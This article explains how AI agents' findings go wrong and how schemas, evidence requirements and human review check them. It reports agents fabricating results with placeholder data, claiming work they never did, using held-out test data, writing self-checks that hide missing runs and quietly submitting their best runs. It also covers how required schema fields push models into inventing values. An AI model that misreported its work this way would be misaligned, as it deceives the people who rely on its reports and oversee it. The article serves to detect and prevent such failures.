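# Checking what AI agents report: output schemas, evidence requirements and human review

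## What an agent's finding is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command shell, a browser or a code search. Companies and researchers give agents tasks that end in a claim, such as that a program has a security flaw, an alert is harmless or an experiment reached 84% accuracy. A finding is that claim plus any evidence the agent attaches to it. Some findings are wrong, and some describe things that never happened, but they can look exactly like correct ones. Checking findings has become a separate job, shared by programs, other models and people.

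Take an imaginary web shop with a page for searching orders by customer name. Behind the page, a program pastes the name into a command for the database, written in the language SQL:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`

A visitor who types `Smith` gets Smith's orders, but can get everyone's by typing `' OR '1'='1`. In this attack, called SQL injection, the quotation mark ends the name early and the rest of the input becomes part of the command, adding a condition that is always true. An agent that has examined the shop might report the finding in the middle column below.

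| Field | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Location | `orders/search.py`, line 88 | Whether the agent opened this file, and in which version |
| Claim | Anyone can run SQL through the name box | What else the agent tried, and what failed |
| Evidence | The line above, and a test request telling the database to wait five seconds, with a response after 5.2 | Whether the agent sent the request, to which address, and how long ordinary requests take |
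| Severity | Critical | Whether the agent had logged in first |
| Confidence | High | What the rating rests on |

Commercial tools use much the same fields. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a help page for its code scanner, lists severity, location, the cited files and line ranges, and how an attacker would reach the flaw and under what preconditions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also shows a rating for "agent confidence". In the shop's case, that rating comes from the same agent that made the claim, so it isn't an independent check.

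Most of the right-hand column is in the trace, the full record of the run: the agent's messages, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and the files it made. People who act on a report often never open the trace. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of papers written by research agents, contrasts this with a human analyst's report, whose author a reader can question. Within the trace, the agent's messages and the tools' outputs are different kinds of evidence, because an agent can run a real tool and then misread or invent what it returned. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure known but under-studied.

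### Five kinds of error

Fabrication is reporting evidence or a result that never existed. In the shop example, the agent never sent the test request, and the 5.2 seconds it reported appear nowhere in its trace.

Invented details can spread into official records, as happened in July 2026 with six vulnerability records about SQLite, a widely used database engine. According to one, the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-51296 Detail*, the program releases a piece of memory at line 3555 and uses it again at line 3575. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, opened the file in the version concerned and found that it had only 2,706 lines. The other five records had similar errors, including references to functions that did not yet exist in that version and to a repair that nobody had made. Berger also ran the attached test inputs, and none caused a crash. The six records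 had severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10, and the Linux company Red Hat had at first given one of them a 10.

Someone who looked at the code could refute such a record in hours. Nair (2026), in *Bug 2507902*, passed a related one to the people who package SQLite for the Fedora system, and one of them closed the ticket as "completely bogus" less than five hours later. Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE, the organisation behind the records, never contacted his team. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* now lists that record as fictitious and rejected. It is less certain who or what wrote the batch, though the cited lines are missing either way. Berger relied partly on an AI-text detector, and Ding and colleagues argue that such detectors do badly on vulnerability reports because people follow rigid templates too when writing them.

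Misattribution is reporting a real value as if it belonged to a different source, run or measure. Here the agent did wait 5.2 seconds for a response, but from the login page of an old test copy of the shop, and the report gives that number as the response time for the order search. A reviewer who searches the trace for "5.2" will find it and may be satisfied. Alfaqeeh and colleagues separate misattribution from fabrication because the two need different remedies. Checking only for invented numbers will miss a misattributed one, so the reviewer has to establish which run produced the number.

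A confident error is a wrong conclusion that an agent draws from real evidence and states with too much certainty. For example, an agent might send the right request to the right page, wait 5.2 seconds for a response, and conclude that its request caused the delay, when the page takes about five seconds for everyone because the database is slow. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt described an agent that reported reading a server's password file. The file was real, but a misplaced quotation mark had made the agent read the one on its own machine. He also warns that some findings reproduce perfectly but don't describe a flaw. Many home storage devices, for instance, intentionally let their users read any file on the device.

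A finding with an invented precondition describes an attack that works only if the attacker has already breached the system. Suppose line 88 takes the name from a settings file on the server, and the agent reports that an attacker who edits this file can run SQL. The claim is true, but the file also holds the database password, so anyone who can edit it could use the password to run SQL directly.

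*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by a developer who publishes as defnull, collects reports of this type. In one, a web server hands out files from a public folder, and the attack works if somebody has already put a link to the system's password file there. In another, an attacker can run code through cookies once the secret key that signs them has leaked. A third shows a function failing on bad input, but the demonstration calls it directly, skipping the safeguards in front of it. In defnull's experience (he gives no counts), such reports are most common when a user explicitly asks an AI for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. He recommends demanding a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic circumstances and rating only what remains without the earlier breach it depends on. He makes an exception for real bugs that make some other common bug far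 worse, though he would usually handle those as ordinary bugs.

People made this mistake long before agents did. Raymond Chen (2026), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, describes a report to Microsoft claiming that an attacker could switch off security features by changing settings that only an administrator can change. He sees such reports so often that he had forgotten writing up the same case before. An older post on the same blog, *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side...*, points out that the attacker started as an administrator and ended as one. The SQLite developers similarly complain that most vulnerability records against their engine assume the attacker can already run any SQL they choose. In most applications, an attacker would first need an SQL injection to do that, and could then stall the database with legal commands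 anyway.

In one variant, the demonstration itself contains the vulnerability. Seth Larson, in *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept*, reports seeing this often on the security teams of several open-source projects. In the shop example, someone would report a vulnerability to the maker of the database software, but the flaw would be in the sample program they sent, which pastes a visitor's text into a command.

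A finding overstates severity when the flaw is real but rated too high. The shop's name box does let a visitor run SQL, but only staff with a login can open the page, and the attack reveals just a few dispatch dates. Anthropic reserves "Critical" for flaws that anyone can exploit over the network, with no login or special conditions, to both read and change data. It rates an SQL injection behind a login High if the attacker can read and change data, and Medium if the attack exposes only a few non-sensitive fields. The shop's finding should therefore be rated Medium rather than Critical.

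The SQLite developers attribute inflated severity ratings to incentives, since bug hunters gain prestige and sometimes money from the number and severity of the records they write. An agent can get severity wrong for a different reason. It often works from the code alone, which may not show who can reach the page, and Anthropic warns that its scanner can miss such things for this reason. A trace is therefore good for exposing fabrication and misattribution but much less useful for catching a wrong severity rating, which requires someone who knows how the organization runs its software.

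### Precision, recall and rare flaws

Precision and recall measure how well a source of findings performs. Precision is the share of reported findings that are true. Recall is the share of all real flaws that the agent reports and that no later check throws out. For example, an agent that flags every line of a program has perfect recall but very low precision.

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could occur, and 20 of them have one. A detector finds 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the places without a flaw.

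- True findings: 90% of 20 = 18
- False findings: 1% of 9,980 ≈ 100
- Precision: 18 / (18 + 100) ≈ 15%

About six findings in seven are false because the base rate, the share of places that have a flaw, is low. Dolan-Gavitt illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

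Finding all 20 flaws would raise the detector's precision only to about 17%, while cutting false alarms from one in a hundred sound places to one in a thousand would raise it to 64%. Precision is also lower when a program has fewer flaws. With 2 real flaws instead of 20, the original detector's precision falls below 2%.

This arithmetic supports adding a second check. Suppose the check discards 95% of the false findings and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. About 16 true and 5 false findings remain, so precision rises from 15% to 76% while recall falls from 90% to 81%. This calculation assumes that the check makes mistakes independently of the detector, which is doubtful when the same model does both jobs. It also assumes that the detector judges a list of places in the program one by one. An agent chooses which code to examine, so its rate of false alarms per place without a flaw is hard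 to determine, and people can usually measure only the precision of the reports they receive. The maintainer of the open-source project curl put that precision at under 5% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

### Why good writing stopped helping

With odds like these, a reviewer needs a quick way to tell which reports are worth an hour of checking. Good writing used to help. Ding and colleagues note that clear language and orderly structure often accompanied careful analysis and reproducible results.

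Economists call this a costly signal. It carries information as long as able people can produce it with less effort than others can. Two studies of job applications on Freelancer.com show such a signal failing. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each application fitted the job advertised. Before language models spread, an application that fitted one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. A better fit also predicted whether the worker would complete the job, but it no longer did after language models spread. Among applicants who used the platform's own AI writing tool, those who put in less effort tended to send better-fitting text. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the tool's launch,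 while employers gave more weight to work history.

For vulnerability reports, the evidence is mostly testimony from the people who read them, and it points the same way as the evidence on job applications. Larson, in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, writes that the typical report is now as long as a blog post and has more than five headings, whether or not the flaw is real, which makes it slower to judge. He had complained earlier, in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*, that invented reports look legitimate at first glance and so take time to refute. Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck is now deciding which potential issues are real, rather than finding them.

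### The kinds of check

If polish costs nothing, a reviewer needs something that a false finding cannot easily supply. The available checks differ in what they look at.

- A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have, for instance that severity is one of four words.
- Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model writes, by letting it choose only those pieces of text that keep the output within the schema.
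- An evidence requirement is a rule that rejects a finding unless it carries a stated kind of evidence that someone or something can check.
- A reference check is a program that looks up what the finding cites, such as line 88 or the 5.2 seconds, in the code or the trace.
- A proof of concept is an input or script that makes a claimed vulnerability show itself when someone runs it.
- Re-execution means running the agent's test or experiment again and comparing the results.
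- A validator is a program that tests a finding without relying on the agent's own account; for the shop it could replay one request with a one-second wait and another with a five-second wait, and time both itself.
- A cross-check is a second judgement of the finding by another run, another model or another method.
- Human review is a person's own examination of the finding and its evidence.

An evidence requirement needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Ding and colleagues propose splitting a claim into the conditions that must all hold, then scoring it by the share of conditions for which the report gives concrete evidence, such as a code reference or a recorded run. For the shop, a visitor must be able to reach the page, the typed text must arrive at line 88 intact, the database must run it, and the attacker must gain something new. The quoted line and the timed request give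 evidence for every condition except the gain, so the finding scores three out of four. It would score the same if the agent had made up the timing, because the score counts evidence without checking it. Ding and colleagues report no experiment testing the proposal.

All of this feeds into triage, the work of deciding which findings are real, how serious they are and who must act. Besides judging a finding true or false, a team using Anthropic's tool can dismiss it as a duplicate or as a risk the team has chosen to accept. Alfaqeeh and colleagues insist that a claim that fails a check is "not verified" and must not count as "false". They would send such claims to a person.

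## How often agents' reports contradict their own records

Anyone with the full trace can compare an agent's report with what the agent did. Researchers have done this mainly for agents that write scientific papers, because those runs leave code, logs and result files. Their figures seem to conflict at first. In one set of papers, 84% failed an integrity check. In another study, 80% of the experiments used made-up or placeholder data. Researchers who checked individual numbers could trace about three quarters of them to the right source.

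### Tracing single numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues did the number-by-number check on papers from a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. For that benchmark, Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. An author of each original paper chose the direction of the follow-up. The agents produced 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs.

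Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that pulls out every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, together with the words around it. In a table, it takes the row label, column header and caption instead. It skips whole numbers, since most of them are counts or years. It then searches the files that the agent's experiments produced for values that round to the number in the paper. If the paper gives a number v to d decimal places, a logged value u matches when

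|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For example, 0.87487 in a result file matches 0.8749 in the paper. The agent's own prose and code don't count as evidence, because an agent can type a number there without running anything.

A large run can contain thousands of values, so a number often has several matches. The program ranks them mostly by how many words the log entry shares with the text around the claim, and a human annotator looks at the best three and can open other files. The annotator then picks one of four labels:

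- Traceable: a result entry gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes.
- Wrong source: the value occurs only for a different experiment, measure, model or run.
- Not found: nothing in the available files supports the value.
- Not a claim: the number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or the program extracted it by mistake.

The program also gives its own verdict on each number, certifying it only if the surrounding words link it clearly enough to one logged result. The annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions without seeing those verdicts. They excluded 45 that they judged not to be claims. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable, 47 had the wrong source and 6 were not found, so about a quarter lacked proper support. The share across whole papers is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately oversampled numbers that the program had certified. With a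 correction for this, roughly three in ten numbers lacked support in the submissions that the researchers had held back for a final test.

The wrong-source numbers include a standard deviation reported as an error rate, a baseline's score reported as the new method's, and one run's result reported as the average of three. Some of the six missing numbers come from earlier literature, and others look like the results of calculations that the agent did while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't call any of them fabricated, so the study doesn't give a fabrication rate. Even if agents invented all six, that would be 3% of the sample.

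The researchers conclude that agents misplace numbers much more often than they invent them, with about four in five unsupported numbers in the wrong-source group after weighting. A control test in the same study weakens that conclusion. The researchers deliberately made numbers from the papers wrong by shifting them a few units in the last decimal place, and 88% of the shifted numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and an annotator could label it "wrong source". If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, chance alone would produce about 47 matches, the same count the annotators reached.

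The better evidence for misattribution comes from what the numbers matched. An invented average would be unlikely to equal the result of one of the three runs behind it. Some matches do look accidental. One agent reported an overhead factor of 1.57, which the annotators matched to a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say such matches were few. Misattribution is probably common in these papers, but the four-in-five figure shouldn't be read as a measurement of how rarely agents invent numbers.

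The labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 41, which rose to 45 after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Both annotators co-wrote the study, though. When the first annotator relabelled 20 older numbers without seeing the original labels, 5 labels changed, all towards "wrong source".

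### Grading whole papers

Lee and colleagues had already graded every submission with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which worked as an agent and could open the files. It answered a list of questions about each submission, for instance whether the reported numbers trace to the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. It graded each submission four times, and a question counted as passed if at least three of the four answers were favourable. One failed question was enough to fail the integrity check, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed. The judge's reasons overlap, since one submission can have several faults:

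| Fault | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Many of the individual faults are small. In examples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues took from the judge's notes, one agent claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repetitions after running nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues left whole numbers like these out of their own sample, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents exaggerate the amount of work they did. The judge found false claims of completed work in half of all submissions, and some of those claims are closer to fabrication than to misattribution.

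Only three agents ever passed the check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including three earlier Claude models, failed every time. An obvious concern is that GPT-6 Astra, the best-scoring agent, was also the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked GPT-6 Astra's grading by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so that ranking doesn't look like an artefact of one judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with a sample this small, the difference between vendors could be due to chance. The researchers didn't determine which judge was right on the 438 answers where the two disagreed.

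Lee and colleagues also compared their judge's verdicts with scientists' opinions. The scientists agreed with the judge in all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. However, they were reading the papers and answering questions about the goal, the main weaknesses and the scientific quality. Their agreement supports the judge's scientific grading, but it is little evidence that the judge read the logs correctly.

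### Earlier systems

The 80% figure comes from an earlier benchmark. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from workshops at machine-learning conferences, but had an agent run experiments for only ten, which they hand-picked as suitable. Most of the ten were about trustworthy AI. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 8 of the 10 tasks, it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. The verdicts came from an automated judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same Claude model.

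Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and these weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 would run from about 44% to 97%.

The study is more useful for showing how the fabrication happened. Chen and colleagues found in the traces that it often followed a crash or a missing piece of software. The agent wrote code that generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication. Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the paper alone, including one where a random method scored 0.65 when guessing should give about 0.5. The automated judge, which also had the code and logs, caught more.

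In a separate count, Chen and colleagues checked papers by their own research agent and by another system, AI Scientist-v2. For each system, they found faked results in more than half of the ten tasks, and found methods that the agent described but never implemented just as often. People confirmed these cases, starting from errors that two models had flagged. This removes false alarms but is much less likely to catch errors that both models missed.

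Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, examined a system they had built. It starts from one published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes up the result. They ran it on three papers to produce 18 manuscripts, then read the text, results and code to choose the best manuscript for each paper. They also had DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, score all 18.

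For one of the originals, the developers chose a manuscript that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring ones contained more hallucinated numbers and claims. DeepReviewer bases its scores on the manuscript, so it has nothing to check the numbers against. It may well give a higher score to a paper that reports a better result than the agent obtained.

In Miyai and colleagues' system, the writing agent used to copy results into tables itself. When they had a program convert the results of some experiments into finished tables instead, copying errors fell significantly, though they don't give an error rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend the same approach for reports in general and expect it to remove most of the misattribution they saw.

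### Why the rates differ

| Study | Unit counted | Who judged | Agents' models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | One number | Two people | Models of 2026 | 53 of 211 lacked the right source |
| Lee and colleagues | One submission | GPT-6 Astra | Models of 2026 | 114 of 135 failed |
| Chen and colleagues | One experiment | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 of 10 used synthetic or placeholder data |

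The failure rate depends most on whether one counts papers or single questions. Of the 135 submissions, 84% failed, but only 20% of the judge's answers to single questions were failures (469 of 2,376). GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of its questions and still failed on 4 of its 15 papers. The gap is wider for long papers. The submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process had about 147 numbers each. If an agent got 99% of them right, and its errors were independent, about three papers in four would still contain at least one wrong number.

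The strict pass mark explains only some of the failures, however. Lee and colleagues also report results for a looser standard, which requires a submission to pass only 90% of the questions, and 104 of the 135 still fail.

The studies also count different things as errors. In *MLR-Bench* the main fault was synthetic data in place of an experiment. The closest category in *Into the Unknown* is hard-coded results, with only 2 cases in 135. That low count doesn't show that newer agents have nearly stopped faking data, because an agent can simulate data without hard-coding the result. The agents' working conditions also differed. The 2026 agents had working code to start from, no time limit and up to five further rounds to finish the job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on a server with four consumer graphics cards, and it tended to fabricate when something broke.

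Newer models seem to do better overall, though progress hasn't been steady. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the integrity questions, Claude Opus 5 passed 60%, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90%. The length of a run doesn't seem to matter in itself. Submissions that failed took a median of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for those that passed, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the link disappears once they account for the agent and the task.

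### What logs cannot show

A missing log entry is ambiguous, because the agent may have computed a value and not saved it. Lee and colleagues required agents to submit records such as a plan dated before the experiments, training logs for each run and a list of what they had tried, but the required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

A log can also agree with the report when both are wrong. In one case Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment in the launch script had run. The program counted 41 of 41 runs as complete, even though four planned experiments were missing. Only someone who went back to the original plan would notice. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions and found some form of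 overly lenient self-checking in 58.

An agent's intent is even harder to establish, because copying the wrong row of a table by mistake leaves the same files behind as deliberately picking the row with the better number. Chen and colleagues suspect that Claude Code had learned to value output that looks complete, but this is a guess from its behaviour. The agent's messages sometimes help. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents repeated almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Checking the submitted numbers against the logs would have found nothing wrong, since each could be a real result.

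## What an output schema guarantees and what it leaves open

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program had to guess from the surrounding words which logged result a number in a paper referred to. A schema removes much of that guesswork by giving each value a named field. Software can guarantee that the field exists and has the right type, but not that the value is true. A badly designed schema can make false values more likely.

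### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. Developers often write schemas in JSON Schema, a standard for describing data in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. Constrained decoding then works as follows:

1. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that covers every permitted output.
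2. Before each token, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all legal tokens u) if t is legal, and 0 if it isn't.

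Suppose the agent from the web shop example has just written `"severity": "`, and the schema allows only one of four words next. For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.12 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Low | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Critical | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |

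Without schema enforcement, the model would probably have written "unknown". The record will instead contain a severity, most likely High, with no sign that the software discarded 60% of the probability.

The software also checks only the next token, which can distort longer answers. Suppose a verdict field allows "confirmed" and "not a flaw". Without constraints, the model would write "confirmed" 40% of the time, "not confirmed" 54% and "not a flaw" 6%. Because "not" is a legal start, the answer still begins with it 60% of the time, but the only legal ending is now "a flaw", so the agent clears the code in 60% of cases. If the software compared whole legal answers, the figure would be 6 / (6 + 40) = 13%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that sampling exactly from whole legal answers is impractical, so the methods that correct this distortion only approximate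 that sampling.

There are two simpler ways to get JSON. A developer can ask for it in the prompt and hope the model complies, or a program can check the finished output against the schema, send any error message back to the model and let it try again.

### How far the guarantee holds

In January 2025, Geng, Cooper and colleagues published JSONSchemaBench, a collection of about 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. In their paper, *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models*, they tested six constrained-decoding systems and counted how many schemas each accepted and for how many it then produced valid output.

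On schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the best system, Guidance, produced valid output for 41%, compared with 13% for the same small model without constraints. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of these schemas, but produced valid output for every one it accepted. On simple function-calling schemas, Guidance reached 96% and the unconstrained model 90%. Geng and colleagues excluded schemas with fewer than ten fields from the experiments as too easy, so a short schema for reporting a finding is unlikely to cause trouble.

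A system can accept a schema and then silently ignore part of it, letting invalid output through. Geng and colleagues checked for this with an official test suite that covers 45 features of JSON Schema. One system, XGrammar, let through invalid output for 38 of them. These results are for software from early 2025, but they are a good reason to validate the finished record even when a decoder has supposedly enforced the schema.

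Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who later wrote *The Format Tax*, compared constrained decoding with checking the output afterwards in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a study for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Some popular constrained decoders covered only about 50% of the 9,558 schemas from JSONSchemaBench. A loop that validates the output and retries covered 95%, and typically added one to three seconds per schema.

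The researchers give several reasons for the gap. Constrained decoders use context-free grammars, which can't express every rule in a real schema, such as a rule that all entries in a list must differ, which requires comparing each new entry with all earlier ones. The model's tokens also don't always match the grammar's units, since one token may close a piece of text and start the next field. And some schemas produce more possible states than the software can handle. The researchers add that models may be unusually good at JSON Schema because their training data contained so much of it, so the result may not apply to other formats.

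### Effects on accuracy

Requiring a format can also change how well a model answers. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, a reply on the blog of a company that makes constrained-decoding software, and blamed poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and found small gains from constraints. On school-level maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the system.

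Two later studies measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, and they disagree about which lowers accuracy more on average. In *The Format Tax*, which tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points.

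The disagreement comes mostly from one model. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and enforcement lowered its score by only about 2 points in one and 1.2 in the other. The 25.3-point loss was on Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which Geng and colleagues had measured gains. Knowing which model is used therefore isn't enough to predict the effect, and a team would have to measure it on its own task and schema.

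Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, offers a partial explanation with experiments on hard competition maths. These used requests for JSON and similar interfaces, but no grammar-constrained decoding. Three things mattered:

- Room to reason: with a schema that had only an answer field, GPT-4o got 17% right. Adding one field for reasoning raised this to 59%.
- Length limits: a long schema cut Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 53%, but half of its answers had hit the length limit. With four times the limit, it scored 84%.
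- Difficulty for the model: GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34% without hitting any limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing.

Fan's later repeats of the long-schema test weaken the Sonnet result. Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% in them, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's side.

Letting the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovers most of the loss in both Fan's study and *The Format Tax*. In the latter, a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened it in 2. Three of the newer closed models in that study lost little or nothing when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on maths when software enforced XML, another data format. Its output was valid, but it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve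 by algebraic constraints".

An agent that investigates first and fills in the form at the end already separates reasoning from formatting, so the form should reduce its accuracy only slightly. However, none of these studies tested agents on long investigations.

### Valid records that are false

Here is a compact schema for the SQL injection in the shop:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
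    "file":         {"type": "string"},
    "line":         {"type": "integer"},
    "url":          {"type": "string"},
    "delay_s":      {"type": "number"},
    "login_needed": {"enum": ["none", "staff", "admin"]},
    "severity":     {"enum": ["Critical", "High", "Medium", "Low"]}
  },
  "required": ["file", "line", "url", "delay_s",
               "login_needed", "severity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
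}
```

An "enum" field allows only the listed values. The last two settings require every field and forbid extra ones. All three records below satisfy this schema.

| Values, in the schema's order | What is false |
|---|---|
| `orders/export.py`, 212, `/orders/export`, 5.2, none, Critical | The shop has no such file, and the agent never sent a request |
| `orders/search.py`, 88, `/orders/search`, 5.2, staff, Medium | The 5.2 seconds came from the login page of an old test copy |
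| `orders/search.py`, 88, `/orders/search`, 5.1, none, Critical | The page is open only to staff, which the agent never checked |

A schema can't catch any of this, because it contains no information about the shop or the agent's run. *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning text into JSON, measured the same limit. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from a small untrained model, but it didn't make the values more accurate.

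### How a required field forces an invention

The schema contributed to the error in the record that wrongly gives "none" for the login. The agent had to fill in `login_needed`, and none of the three permitted values let it record that it didn't know.

Some prompts explicitly tell the model to fill such gaps. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models that can't find a required value to use the schema's default if it has one, and otherwise the first value in the enum. In the shop's schema, this rule would turn an unchecked login into "none" and an unknown severity into "Critical".

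Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether models invent values without being told to. He gave thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in 40 of 40 when it had to fill in a JSON form with required fields. Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction every time they had to fill in the form.

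A rate of 100% is less surprising than it sounds, because a model could answer honestly only by breaking the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A program expecting JSON would treat that explanation as a crash.

The type of field also affects whether a model invents a value. In a second test, Usman used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, an enum field, in all 20 trials, but never invented a quotation. It wrote "no quote available" instead, since a free text field allows that answer.

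Lists cause a similar problem when the schema sets a minimum length. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to extract items such as requests in emails from 558 real documents. When a document had fewer items than the schema's minimum of three or five, 55% of the lists were too long, compared with 35% when the schema set no minimum. With constrained decoding, 90% were too long. Most of the extra entries were text from the document, such as an email's sign-off, and about half would pass a check that the text occurs in the source.

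Requiring even one entry is enough to cause false entries. When documents contained nothing to find, enforcing this minimum raised the share of outputs with at least one entry from 35% to 82%. An agent that must return at least one finding faces the same problem when the program it examines has no flaws.

These results also qualify the 95% from the validate-and-retry study, which counts outputs that fit the schema, whether or not they are true. When Barali and Paudel sent lists that were too short for the schema back to the model with the error message, the retry often replaced a correct short list with a padded one. Among those lists, the share with more entries than the document supported rose from 10% to 69% for one model and from 14% to 78% for another.

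### Leaving room for an honest answer

A better schema for the shop would give the agent a way to report what it doesn't know. In outline, the changed fields could look like this:

```text
observed:
  trace_entry   text or null
  delay_s       number or null
  baseline_s    number or null
inferred:
  login_needed  none | staff | admin | not_checked
  severity      Critical | High | Medium | Low | not_rated
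```

The observed fields hold what the tools returned, and the inferred fields hold what the agent concluded from it. `baseline_s` is the page's usual response time, which would show if the page is slow for everyone. `trace_entry` identifies the logged request so a program can look it up.

A nullable field, which can hold the value null to show that it is explicitly empty, makes some errors easier to classify. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes a null field from a missing one. The model has omitted something if it leaves out a field that has a value in the source, and it has made something up if it gives a value when the correct answer is null.

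Rules can also link fields. If `trace_entry` is null, `delay_s` must be null as well, and if the login is "not_checked", the severity must be "not_rated". JSON Schema can express both rules, but it can't compare two numbers in a record, so checking that the delay exceeds the baseline by four seconds takes a small extra program. Such rules catch contradictions, but a consistent set of invented values will pass them all.

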